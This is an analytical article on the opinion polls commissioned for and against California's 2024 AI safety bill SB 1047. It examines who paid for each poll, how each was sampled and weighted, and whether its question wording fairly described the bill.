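# Public opinion polls on California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and the dispute over their wording

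## What was SB 1047, and why did both sides commission polls on it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. While the bill was pending, organisations on both sides published opinion polls that seemed to contradict each other. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours AI regulation, reported support of 59 to 70 percent among Californians. The California Chamber of Commerce (the Chamber), a business association that opposed the bill, reported 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against.

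Each pollster had to describe the bill to respondents in a few sentences. Judging those descriptions takes some knowledge of what was in it.

### What the bill required

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further for its own purposes) was covered only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. Wiener aimed the bill at the next generation of models and the companies that could afford to build them. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in The American Prospect on 28 August 2024 that $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any model then known.

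The bill's concern was "critical harm": chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other events that kill many people or do damage on a similar scale. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the duties in the final version. A developer would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, give it to the state Attorney General and review it every year
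- assess, before using or releasing a covered model, whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and add suitable safeguards
- take "reasonable care" to avoid that risk, and protect the model against unauthorised access and misuse
- keep the ability to shut down completely any covered model under its own control
- hire an outside auditor every year and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance

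The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents, and it would have protected whistleblowers among their employees and contractors. A separate part provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers.

The bill made the Attorney General responsible for enforcement, with the power to sue for damages or an injunction. Civil penalties applied only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to people or property. According to Lovely's summary, the state could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had either ignored its own safety plan or written one that fell short of industry best practice.

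### Two versions of one bill

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the state Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. On 15 August, after advice from industry, Wiener amended it heavily. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed office in California's Government Operations Agency that would have issued guidance and received developers' certifications, and gave part of its role to a nine-member board. They also removed criminal penalties for perjury, narrowed the Attorney General's power to act before any harm occurred, and replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care".

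The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Bustamante, in a note for the European legal bulletin *IRIS*, gives the Senate vote as 30 to 9. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives it as 29 to 9.

At least four of the polls, including the Chamber's, finished interviewing before 15 August, so their respondents were judging a draft that never reached the governor. How much this distorts a result depends on whether the question concerned anything that changed. Safety testing and the Attorney General's role were in the bill before and after, so questions about them still mostly apply. But the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 4–5 August included a question on whether the Frontier Model Division should stay in the bill, and ten days later Wiener removed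 it. The Chamber's pollster told respondents that the bill would create a new state regulatory agency, which was at least a loose description of the division during the interviews on 9–12 August. By 28 August, when the Chamber was promoting the result, the division was no longer in the bill.

### The two camps

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that backs the bill and helps develop it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth group. The bill's supporters also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Bengio called the bill a bare minimum and argued that it left developers free to choose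 their own tests.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the Chamber and other trade associations, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was starting an AI company, also opposed it, arguing that nobody would build on an openly released model if its developer might have to switch it off. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, objected that the bill dealt with hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. The AI company Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

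Kohler traces the disagreement to a few questions: whether frontier models might cause a catastrophe, whether Congress would act in time if so, and whether it would be better to regulate misuse than development. Polls can't settle any of these, so their value to either camp was political.

### One governor, many press releases

SB 1047 had large majorities in the legislature, so opponents saw a veto as their last good chance and lobbied Newsom before the final votes. On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it a day later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby and a separate body from the California Chamber, also asked for a veto in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August. The American Prospect also reported that Andreessen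 Horowitz and Y Combinator had each hired lobbyists with links to the governor.

Newsom had declined to take a position on the bill. Statewide polls are meant to represent the electorate that a governor answers to. Supporters could use a large majority to warn him that a veto would hurt him politically, while a poll with more people against the bill than for it would have made it easier for a Democratic governor to block a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

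The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was open about using polls in this way. In *New Poll*, the release for its July survey, it describes its mission as channelling how Americans feel about AI and pressing lawmakers to act, and cites a need to "both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI was already asking in July whether Newsom should sign the bill, weeks before the Assembly voted. The headline on its third poll, in August, was that voters would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill.

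Each side then publicised the results that favoured it. On 23 July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also wanted the bill, republished AIPI's July result in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter, which people in state politics read, just before the final floor votes. According to Lovely, the Chamber did not publish the full results until later that day. Once the question was public, Wiener called it the most manipulative "push poll" question he had ever seen. (Strictly, a push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey, but Wiener was using the looser sense of a poll with a strongly leading question.) The next day, his office announced the bill's passage and claimed that public polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support".

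On 18 September, Economic Security Project Action, one of the sponsors' organisations, published a national poll. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80 percent of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill. The campaign page *Help spread the word!*, which asked influencers to post videos addressed to the governor, restated this as 80 percent of Americans supporting the bill, changing both the population and the question.

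Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, one day before his deadline. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins its argument by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. His main objection, in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), was that the bill considered a model's size but not how people used it. He argued that large systems would face strict rules even for trivial tasks that involved no sensitive data or critical decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his related concern that a law covering only large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom also named Li among the experts who would help the state design something better.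 His announcement does not mention a poll.

In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, Brice (2024) reported in *Fortune* that nearly 80 percent of voters nationally had supported the bill in a YouGov poll, but did not mention that a sponsor's organisation had paid for it. After the veto, the sponsors counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition behind the bill, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. That figure comes from a May survey, three months before the amendments.

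### How to read these polls

It helps to know first who paid for a poll, though sponsorship doesn't make a result false. The client usually has a say in the questions and can keep a disappointing result private, so the commissioned polls that newspapers report are probably not a representative sample of all commissioned polls.

The polls also differed in whom they interviewed and how they found them. Seven of the eight SB 1047 polls in the table below covered Californians, and at least four of those seven covered only likely voters. The YouGov poll covered registered voters across the United States, so it is only indirect evidence about California. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) drew its sample from the state's voter file and reached people by phone, email and text, in English and Spanish. AIPI used online panels. If a panel is opt-in, its members signed up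 to take surveys and may differ from other voters in unmeasured ways.

Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. Suppose women are 52 percent of voters but 60 percent of a sample. Each woman's answer then counts as 52/60, or about 0.87 of a person, and each man's as 48/40, or 1.2. In Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), which contains the full results of the YouGov poll, the weights cover gender, age, race, education, region and 2020 presidential vote. They range from 0.35 to 3.5, so one respondent could count ten times as much as another. Weighting corrects only for the listed traits, so it would not remove the error if panel members worry more about technology than other voters of the same age, education and politics.

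Weighting also reduces precision. The margin of error is the most that sampling chance alone should move a result in 95 of 100 samples. For a random sample of *n* people and a result near 50 percent, it is about 98/√*n* percentage points, or 2.9 for YouGov's 1,136 respondents. Unequal weights widen it by a factor of √(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. YouGov's CV was 0.37, which raises the margin to 3.1. The quantity under the root, called the design effect, is 1.14 here, so the 1,136 weighted interviews provide about as much information as 1,000 unweighted ones.

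The same arithmetic shows why the published margins are hard to compare. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) had 1,000 respondents and a margin of ±5.2 points. If AIPI calculated it as YouGov did, the design effect was about 2.8 and the effective sample about 355 people. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, the memo on the Chamber's poll, reports ±3.09 on 1,005 respondents. That is 98/√*n*, with no allowance for weighting, and Rosenblatt does not say whether the pollster weighted the answers. The Chamber's smaller margin therefore does not show that its poll was more precise.

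A margin of error doesn't account for a slanted question or a skewed panel. AIPI's second poll found 65 percent support and the Chamber's found 28 percent, though they were conducted within about a week of each other. With samples of a thousand, that 37-point gap is too large to be explained by chance.

The table lists the polls in order of fieldwork. AIPI's releases name no outside polling firm, and The American Prospect reported AIPI's third poll without interview dates or a sample size. AIPI wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation (AI Policy Institute, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). University researchers conducted the last poll, and *Poll* (Hetrick, 2024) reported its result the day after the veto. The table omits a survey of Latino voters by the Latino Community Foundation because the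 sponsors cited it without dates or a sample size.

| Commissioner | Pollster | Dates (2024) | Population | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | 18–22 May | Likely California voters | 800 |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | California voters | 1,000 |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | California voters | 1,000 |
| The Chamber | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | 9–12 August | Likely California voters | 1,005 |
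| AIPI | AIPI | Published by 28 August | Californians | – |
| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 11–13 September | US registered voters | 1,136 |
| AIPI, with Dean Ball | AIPI | 13–14 September | Likely California voters | 1,018 |
| Cal State Long Beach, with the University of Southern California (USC) | Researchers at both universities and Cal Poly Pomona | 12–25 September | Likely California voters | 1,685 |

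## What did the supporters' polls ask and find, and how sound were they?

AIPI gave respondents arguments from both sides before asking what they thought of SB 1047, and its three summer polls found support of 59, 65 and 70 percent. The sponsors' pollsters described the bill without giving any arguments against it, and found 77 percent support in California and 78 percent nationally. It is unclear how much of this support came from the wording, and whether the samples were good enough to justify the claims supporters based on them.

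### AIPI's July question

The AI Policy Institute opened its survey of 9 July with one long question. The institute described SB 1047 as a law that would make companies developing advanced AI "conduct safety tests", and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". It then gave the supporters' case in 47 words, saying that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, so California must ensure that developers take precautions. It gave the opponents' case in 55 words, saying that the bill would harm innovation, that its supporters "are fear mongering", that needless red tape would push companies out of California, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most.

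Respondents could support the bill, oppose it or answer "not sure". Overall, 59 percent supported it, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were unsure (the figures are rounded). Democrats favoured the bill by 71 percent to 10, independents by 51 to 24 and Republicans by 44 to 33.

AIPI's description of the bill is accurate but incomplete, and it is flattering. Few people object to "appropriate" precautions, and the supporters' argument uses the word too. AIPI also left out the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalties and the Attorney General's power to act before any harm occurred, all of which were in the July draft. Not all the omissions favour the supporters, though. AIPI never told respondents that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, which would have weakened the opponents' point about small developers.

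The weakest part of the question is "fear mongering", an accusation about motives that makes the people voicing it sound unpleasant. In the letter excerpted in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, an industry coalition opposed to the bill did call the harms it targeted "theoretical", but that is a claim about evidence.

AIPI's summary of the economic objections is closer to what opponents wrote. Local News Matters quotes Meta's warning that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and a letter in which Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders argued that its vague language could "kill California tech". The summary omits two other objections. Chamber of Progress complained in its letter that it was unclear which models the bill covered, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts.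 The federal argument might have appealed to people who want AI regulated, but not by one state.

Nobody tested whether a more neutral phrase would have changed the result much. The accusation might have helped the opponents by giving respondents a reason to discount the talk of biological weapons. AIPI used it again in early August, but it does not appear in the main question that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball in September. A Democratic strategist unconnected with the bill compared AIPI's late August question with the Chamber's and told The American Prospect that one could argue about which arguments AIPI had picked, but that it "at least attempts to present balanced arguments". That also seems true of AIPI's July question.

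The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a polling group at the University of Maryland, used a higher standard in a 2025 national survey. It had experts from each side of the debate review its briefings and confirm that the arguments were the strongest ones in use. AIPI reports no such review for its July poll.

This matters more because the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had a stake in the answer, which gave it a reason to prefer wording that would show support for regulation. In its July release, AIPI says its core mission is "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI and wants regulation. It also argues that politicians have an incentive to back a slowdown because most voters do.

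AIPI's best defence is that it publishes its questions. Its releases link to full toplines (overall results for each question) and crosstabs (results by group), and critics can object to the phrase "fear mongering" only because AIPI printed it. Publication also lets readers catch mistakes. The July release puts support for mandatory testing at 73 percent, but the toplines show 67 percent for that item and 73 percent for emergency shutdown. The release also describes support as "even higher" among independents, at 51 percent, although it was 59 percent among all voters. Both errors make the bill look more popular than the results show, though neither changes the overall picture.

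### Items on single provisions

After the main question, AIPI asked respondents whether they supported or opposed each of eight elements of the bill. None of these questions included an argument against the element.

| Element, as AIPI described it | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities and public risks | 74 | 5 | 20 |
| Cybersecurity, testing and risk management for high-risk models | 73 | 9 | 18 |
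| Emergency shutdown capability | 73 | 6 | 20 |
| Liability for catastrophic harms | 70 | 9 | 20 |
| Testing for the capability to cause catastrophic harm | 67 | 11 | 22 |
| Cloud providers to track who builds models and assess risks | 59 | 11 | 31 |
| Public cloud platform for safe AI research | 54 | 11 | 35 |
| Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance | 53 | 13 | 34 |

Net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) was 69 points for safety measures and 39 for the bill as a whole. The missing opposing argument may not explain the whole difference, because people can like safety measures and still dislike a particular law that requires them. Respondents had also just heard the general case against the bill.

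Several items were slanted in a different way, because they contained their own justification. Asking about measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety" gives respondents the reason to say yes. Support was highest where the item named a danger or an emergency, and lowest where it named a new office or a public computing platform. That 21-point spread is mildly reassuring, since it means respondents weren't agreeing with everything they were asked. But the high numbers are weak evidence about SB 1047, because a voter who favours preventing hazardous capabilities hasn't said what doing so should cost or who should enforce it.

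### Early August and Anthropic's amendments

By its second poll, on 4–5 August, the AI Policy Institute was also arguing about which version of the bill should pass. It tested several changes that Anthropic had proposed, after giving respondents arguments for and against. Overall, 65 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support among Republicans was 57 percent, 13 points higher than in July.

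| Issue | Chose the stricter option (%) | Chose the looser option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bill as it is, or moderate it | 55 | 23 |
| Enforce safety standards before harm, or impose liability only afterwards | 69 | 17 |
| Broad or narrow whistleblower protections | 69 | 17 |
| Keep or remove the Frontier Model Division | 56 | 16 |
| Forbid or allow redactions in published safety protocols | 51 | 25 |

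Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill that tech companies had not influenced. That claim is far too strong. Hardly anyone outside Sacramento and the AI industry can have had a settled opinion on whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors. Respondents new to the issue could only go by their general impression of the options, and one option in each pair sounded safer. For example, on whether to moderate the bill, AIPI paired the claim that AI is increasingly powerful and calls for a "safety first approach" with a warning about a possible "chilling effect on innovation".

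The answers fit a general preference for caution, but they are much weaker evidence of what respondents thought about the particular trade-offs that Anthropic raised. Redaction, for example, involves a conflict between two kinds of safety, because a fully public protocol could reveal security details to people who want to misuse a model. Opinion was most evenly split on this question, although a bare majority still opposed redactions, which the final bill allowed.

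### Did support grow over the summer?

In October an article in The Guardian said that majorities for the bill "rose over time". AIPI's polls did find support rising from 59 to 65 to 70 percent, but sampling error or other changes between the polls could explain the increase.

The first step, from 59 to 65, could be chance. The usual test divides the change by its standard error to get a number called *z*, and a change passes the conventional 5 percent threshold if *z* exceeds 1.96. A margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so AIPI's published margins of 5.2 and 4.9 points imply standard errors of 2.65 and 2.50. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

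√(2.65² + 2.50²) ≈ 3.65, so *z* = 6 / 3.65 ≈ 1.65

That falls short, but someone who treated both polls as simple random samples of 1,000 would get a *z* of about 2.7 and wrongly conclude that support had risen.

The main change between July and early August was that more people were willing to give an answer. Opposition also rose, from 20 percent to 25, while the share who were unsure fell from 22 percent to 10. Net support went from 39 points to 40. Among people who took a side, the share backing the bill slipped from 75 percent to 72.

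The changes in the other items are hard to explain by a change of mind about SB 1047. Support for safety measures rose from 74 to 83 percent, for cybersecurity and testing from 73 to 83, for emergency shutdown from 73 to 82 and for liability from 70 to 80. The share siding with the supporters' arguments rose from 57 to 70. Four weeks of news may have made Californians keener on every part of the bill by about the same amount, but a change in who answered, or in how AIPI offered the "not sure" option, seems at least as likely.

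The full rise from 59% to 70% is too large to attribute to chance. Even if the third poll was as imprecise as July's, *z* would be about 2.9. But the rise is evidence of a change in opinion only if the question stayed the same. The American Prospect quotes the opening sentence of the late August question, which matches July's word for word. The strategist's comment shows that the question also included arguments for and against the bill, but the article does not print them. If AIPI rewrote those arguments, the new wording could account for some of the 11-point rise.

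The increase also cannot show that voters welcomed Wiener's amendments of 15 August. The opening sentence covered safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, but did not mention the Frontier Model Division or the other parts he removed.

### AIPI's samples

AIPI weighted its web-panel answers by education, gender, race, 2020 election results and "survey engagement". It does not define "survey engagement" in its July methodology note, but the aim is presumably to stop habitual survey-takers from dominating the results.

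The polls were heavily weighted, which reduced their effective sample sizes. The July poll had a design effect of about 2.8, leaving an effective sample of only about 355. By the same calculation, the early August poll had a design effect of about 2.5 and an effective sample of about 400. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) seems to weight its polls this heavily as a regular practice. Its *AIPI Survey*, a separate questionnaire with 1,053 respondents, has a margin of error of 4.9 points, which implies a design effect of 2.6.

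A design effect of 2.8 means that the standard deviation of AIPI's weights was about 1.3 times their average, compared with 0.37 times for YouGov's. AIPI's raw sample must have differed a good deal from the electorate, so a fairly small number of people represented the groups that were undersampled. If those people were not typical of their groups, weighting would have magnified the error.

This does not cast doubt on the majority in AIPI's July poll. With an effective sample of 355, the 39-point lead has a margin of error of about 8 points. Panel bias is harder to rule out, but it would have to be very large to erase the lead. The true split would be even only if the panel overstated support by nearly 20 points and understated opposition by as much.

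The small samples undermine a popular claim about tech workers' support for the bill. AIPI reported that 64 percent of tech workers supported it, and the Future of Life Institute highlighted that figure when it republished the poll. Senator Scott Wiener's office went further when the Assembly passed the bill, saying that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support it.

The July crosstabs from the AI Policy Institute show 64 percent support among people who work in tech and 58 percent among everyone else. They don't give the size of either group, but support for the Frontier Model Division was 71 percent among tech workers, 51 percent among others and 53 percent overall, so tech workers made up around a tenth of the weighted sample. Results on other questions suggest a somewhat larger share. A share of 10 to 15 percent would be 100 to 150 people, or an effective sample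 of perhaps 35 to 55 after weighting. The margin of error on the 64 percent is then about 13 to 16 points, so the 6-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

How tech workers compare with other respondents also depends on the item. They were keener than others on the Frontier Model Division, but they supported mandatory testing for catastrophic capabilities by 60 to 23, compared with 68 to 9 among everyone else. AIPI's release obscured this contrast because it gave tech workers' support for testing as 70 percent, another figure that belongs to the emergency shutdown item. The crosstabs are decent evidence that more tech workers favoured the bill than opposed it, since 64 to 17 is a wide lead even for a tiny sample, but they are no evidence that tech workers were more favourable than other Californians. The category also covers tech workers in general, not AI developers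 specifically.

### The sponsors' polls

David Binder Research drew its May sample from the voter file, which was better than relying on people who had signed up to take surveys, but its question was worse. Its 3.5-point margin of error is the figure for a simple random sample of 800, so it does not account for any weighting.

Binder told respondents that the proposal would require companies building the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If testing showed that a system could cause "catastrophic harm to society", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The examples of harm involved the financial system, the power grid and biological weapons. The Attorney General could hold accountable a company that failed to comply. This is a fair outline of the bill's main duties, but it includes three frightening examples and doesn't mention compliance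 costs, open-source developers or companies leaving the state.

On that description, 77 percent supported the bill, 55 percent strongly. Binder then told respondents more about the core provisions, and support rose to 82 percent. The memo mentions no opposing arguments at this stage either, so the increase shows only that support grows slightly when people hear more of the sponsors' case. The same survey found that 66 percent did not trust tech companies to focus adequately on safety, and that 86 percent considered AI safety regulation an important priority for California. The memo does not give the order of the questions. If Binder asked these two first, they could have primed respondents to favour the bill.

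The party figures suggest how much Binder's results depended on leaving out the arguments against the bill. Binder found support of 73 percent among Republicans and 82 percent among Democrats, and presented this as bipartisan agreement "at levels rarely witnessed". AIPI's July question, which mentioned red tape and companies leaving, found 44 percent among Republicans and 71 percent among Democrats. Binder's figure was 29 points higher among Republicans and 11 points higher among Democrats. The polls also differed in sample, month and description of the bill, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the pattern is what one would expect if the case against regulation appeals mainly to Republicans and Binder's respondents never heard it. The Guardian article refers to six statewide polls that gave pro and con arguments and found strong majorities. AIPI's polls fit that description, but Binder's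 published question does not.

For Economic Security Project Action's national poll in September, YouGov used Binder's description almost word for word, adding an introduction about the bill's possible national impact. It found 78 percent in favour (54 percent strongly), 12 percent against and 10 percent unsure. This was within a point of Binder's result, even though Binder drew its sample from California's voter file and YouGov used a national online panel. Differences between the two populations could be hiding an effect of using an online panel, but the description probably mattered more than how respondents were recruited.

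YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, without offering a "not sure" option. Respondents favored signing by 80 to 20, the source of the sponsor's headline figure. Leaving out "not sure" forced undecided people to choose, which is a fair criticism, but it narrowed the bill's lead from 66 points to 60. If everyone who had taken a side stuck to it, 2 of the 10 points of undecided voters went to signing and 8 to rejecting. The one-sided description just before the question is a far bigger problem than the missing option.

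The sponsors also cited a survey of Latino voters. In its press release on the YouGov poll, Economic Security Project Action reported 75 percent support for SB 1047 from question 34 of that survey. The Latino Community Foundation (2024), a Californian non-profit, commissioned the survey from BSP Research, which interviewed 902 voters online and by phone, in English or Spanish, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The foundation's announcement does not mention SB 1047, but it reports that 8 in 10 would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports regulating AI "to ensure it is safe, secure, and trustworthy", wording that is hard to disagree with. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' list of the bill's supporters, which includes the foundation. Without the wording of question 34, the 75 percent figure adds little to the other polls.

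## What did the Chamber of Commerce poll ask, and was its wording fair?

The Chamber's pollster, Bold Decision, left out the case for SB 1047 and got part of the bill wrong, while the sponsors' pollsters left out the case against it. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online from 9 to 12 August 2024 and found 28 percent in favour of the bill, 46 percent against and 26 percent neutral. Twenty-one percent were strongly opposed and 11 percent strongly in favour.

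### What respondents read before the bill

Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, listed five questions in the memo on the poll. The first two were unobjectionable. 87 percent of respondents said they had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, and 33 percent viewed it positively, compared with 26 percent who viewed it negatively.

The third question began with a one-sided case for AI. Bold Decision reminded respondents that California had long led the world in technology and told them that many people expect AI to benefit consumers. It also cited unnamed experts as saying that AI could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs to California within five years. It then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry. Forty-two percent said "very" and 38 percent said "somewhat".

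A forecast of eleven million new jobs is hard to believe for a state of about 39 million people. Neither the jobs forecast nor the investment forecast appears in Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study of SB 1047 on the website of the Chamber's foundation. The study is dated the last day of the poll's interviews. Encina counted 111,259 Californian jobs in 2023 in the research and development category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, and the jobs forecast is about a hundred times that number. The investment forecast is easier to believe. It works out at $80 billion a year, roughly three times what AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised in 2023.

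This matters for the bill question because earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. They bring certain considerations to mind, and people may try to keep their answers consistent. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from December 2008. When Pew asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, 78 percent said they were dissatisfied. The figure was 88 percent among people who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president, even though that question gave them no new information.

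A lead-in that argues for something can shift answers more. In February 2024 the polling company Ipsos tested a joke from the British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which a civil servant explains how to get opposite poll results on bringing back national service (compulsory military service). Ipsos' *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* explains that half of 2,158 British adults first answered questions that cast national service in a good light, about teenage crime and lack of discipline in schools. The other half first answered questions that cast it in a bad light, about war and giving young people guns. *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (Brody, 2024) reports that the first group favoured national service by 45 to 38 percent and the second opposed it by 48 to 34 percent. That is a 21-point swing in net support, but the earlier questions don't account for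 all of it, because Ipsos asked the first group whether they would favour national service and the second whether they would oppose it.

Bold Decision asked one lead-in question where Ipsos asked four, but that question set up the argument against the bill that followed. Four out of five respondents agreed that California should lead in AI, with millions of jobs apparently at stake. They then read that SB 1047 might drive AI companies away, so opposing the bill was consistent with the answer they had just given. The poll cannot show how many people this influenced, because Bold Decision did not ask part of its sample about the bill before the lead-in question.

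### An agency that could "determine" how to build AI

Bold Decision described SB 1047 in three sentences and asked respondents whether they supported or opposed it, "given everything you just read". The fair comparison is with the bill's 3 July text, the current version during the interviews (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

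According to the first sentence, the bill would create "a new California state regulatory agency". This was accurate enough, because the July text still contained the Frontier Model Division, under a new five-member board. A division may not technically be an agency, but this one could issue regulations and charge fees, and few voters would care about the distinction.

According to the same sentence, the agency would "determine how AI models can be developed", which was an exaggeration. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and chosen their own tests, and they would not have needed the Division's permission to train or release a model. The Division would have reviewed their annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and issued guidance, which developers would have had to "consider" alongside guidance from federal and other standards bodies.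 Its strongest power would have been to update, starting in 2027, the computing thresholds used to determine which models the bill covered.

The Chamber's reading has some merit, though. The July text let the Division issue "standards" and set more specific requirements under the developers' duties. It also required the Division to draft model jury instructions addressing how its regulations should count in court. A cautious company would probably have treated the guidance as more than advice. Supporters of the bill pointed out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the Division's guidance for auditors had never been mandatory. A fair description would have said that the new body would oversee developers of the most expensive models. An analysis for the California Assembly used similar wording and described the models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

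### Fines on "small startup companies"

In the second and worst sentence, Bold Decision told respondents that the state might fine "small startup companies" as much as "tens of millions of dollars" for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". The amount is defensible, but the rest of the claim is false.

The July text set the maximum civil penalty as a share of *C*, the market price of the computing power used to train the model:

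- first violation: 10 percent of *C*
- any later violation: 30 percent of *C*

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine is $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A first fine could reach $20 million only if the model cost at least $200 million to train. But a developer that broke the law twice could owe $40 million on a $100 million model, before any damages or legal fees, so "tens of millions" reasonably describes the largest penalties.

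But the same formula rules out small companies, because a developer would have to spend $100 million on computing for a single model before it could face a $10 million fine. According to Encina's own figures, Bay Area AI startups raised $27.4 billion in 803 deals in 2023, or about $34 million per deal. The average deal would have paid for a third of the cheapest covered model.

Encina Advisors concedes that the $100 million threshold was meant to exclude smaller startups, but argues that they could not be sure of being exempt. Quoting the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, it says it was unclear whether the $100 million included data and researchers' salaries. The July text of the bill counted only the cost of computing power, at average market prices for cloud computing. Encina also argues that computing power keeps growing, so startups' models would eventually cross the threshold.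 They would have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million, and it adjusted that figure only for inflation.

Encina could have made a better argument from the bill's rules on fine-tuning. As the bill stood in July, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model was also covered if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and less as computing got cheaper. So a well-funded startup might have come under the bill without training a $100 million model of its own. But a startup that could spend that much on fine-tuning in 2024 would not have been "small" in any ordinary sense.

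The poll referred to "orders from state bureaucrats", but the Division had no power to give developers orders. Companies would have risked fines for breaking duties written into the law itself, and only after the Attorney General had sued them. The Labor Commissioner could also sue over the whistleblower rules. The July text mentions orders by an official in one place, a provision for the Division to advise on what the governor could order in a state of emergency, and that provision carries no fines.

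One point in the Chamber's favor, which its critics missed, is that the July text let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty even if a violation had harmed nobody. The August amendments limited these penalties to cases of harm or a threat to public safety, Pluribus News reported. When Lovely objected in The American Prospect that the state could sue only after harm or an imminent threat, he was describing the amended bill, which respondents had not been asked about.

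### Companies leaving, and what was missing

In its third sentence, Bold Decision told respondents that "some say burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies out of the state or the country, taking investment and jobs with them. Some people did say this, and the claim was central to the Chamber's campaign. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), published on 23 August, repeats Encina's conclusion that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would shut down or leave.

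The prediction that companies would leave California was weak. Encina describes the industry's size and value and argues that the bill would create uncertainty about liability, but it does not estimate how many companies would go. It also thinks that those leaving would find other American states more attractive than moving overseas. Wiener replied, in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, that moving would achieve nothing because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Researchers at leading AI companies were blunter, and one told Lovely that the idea of an exodus was "bullshit".

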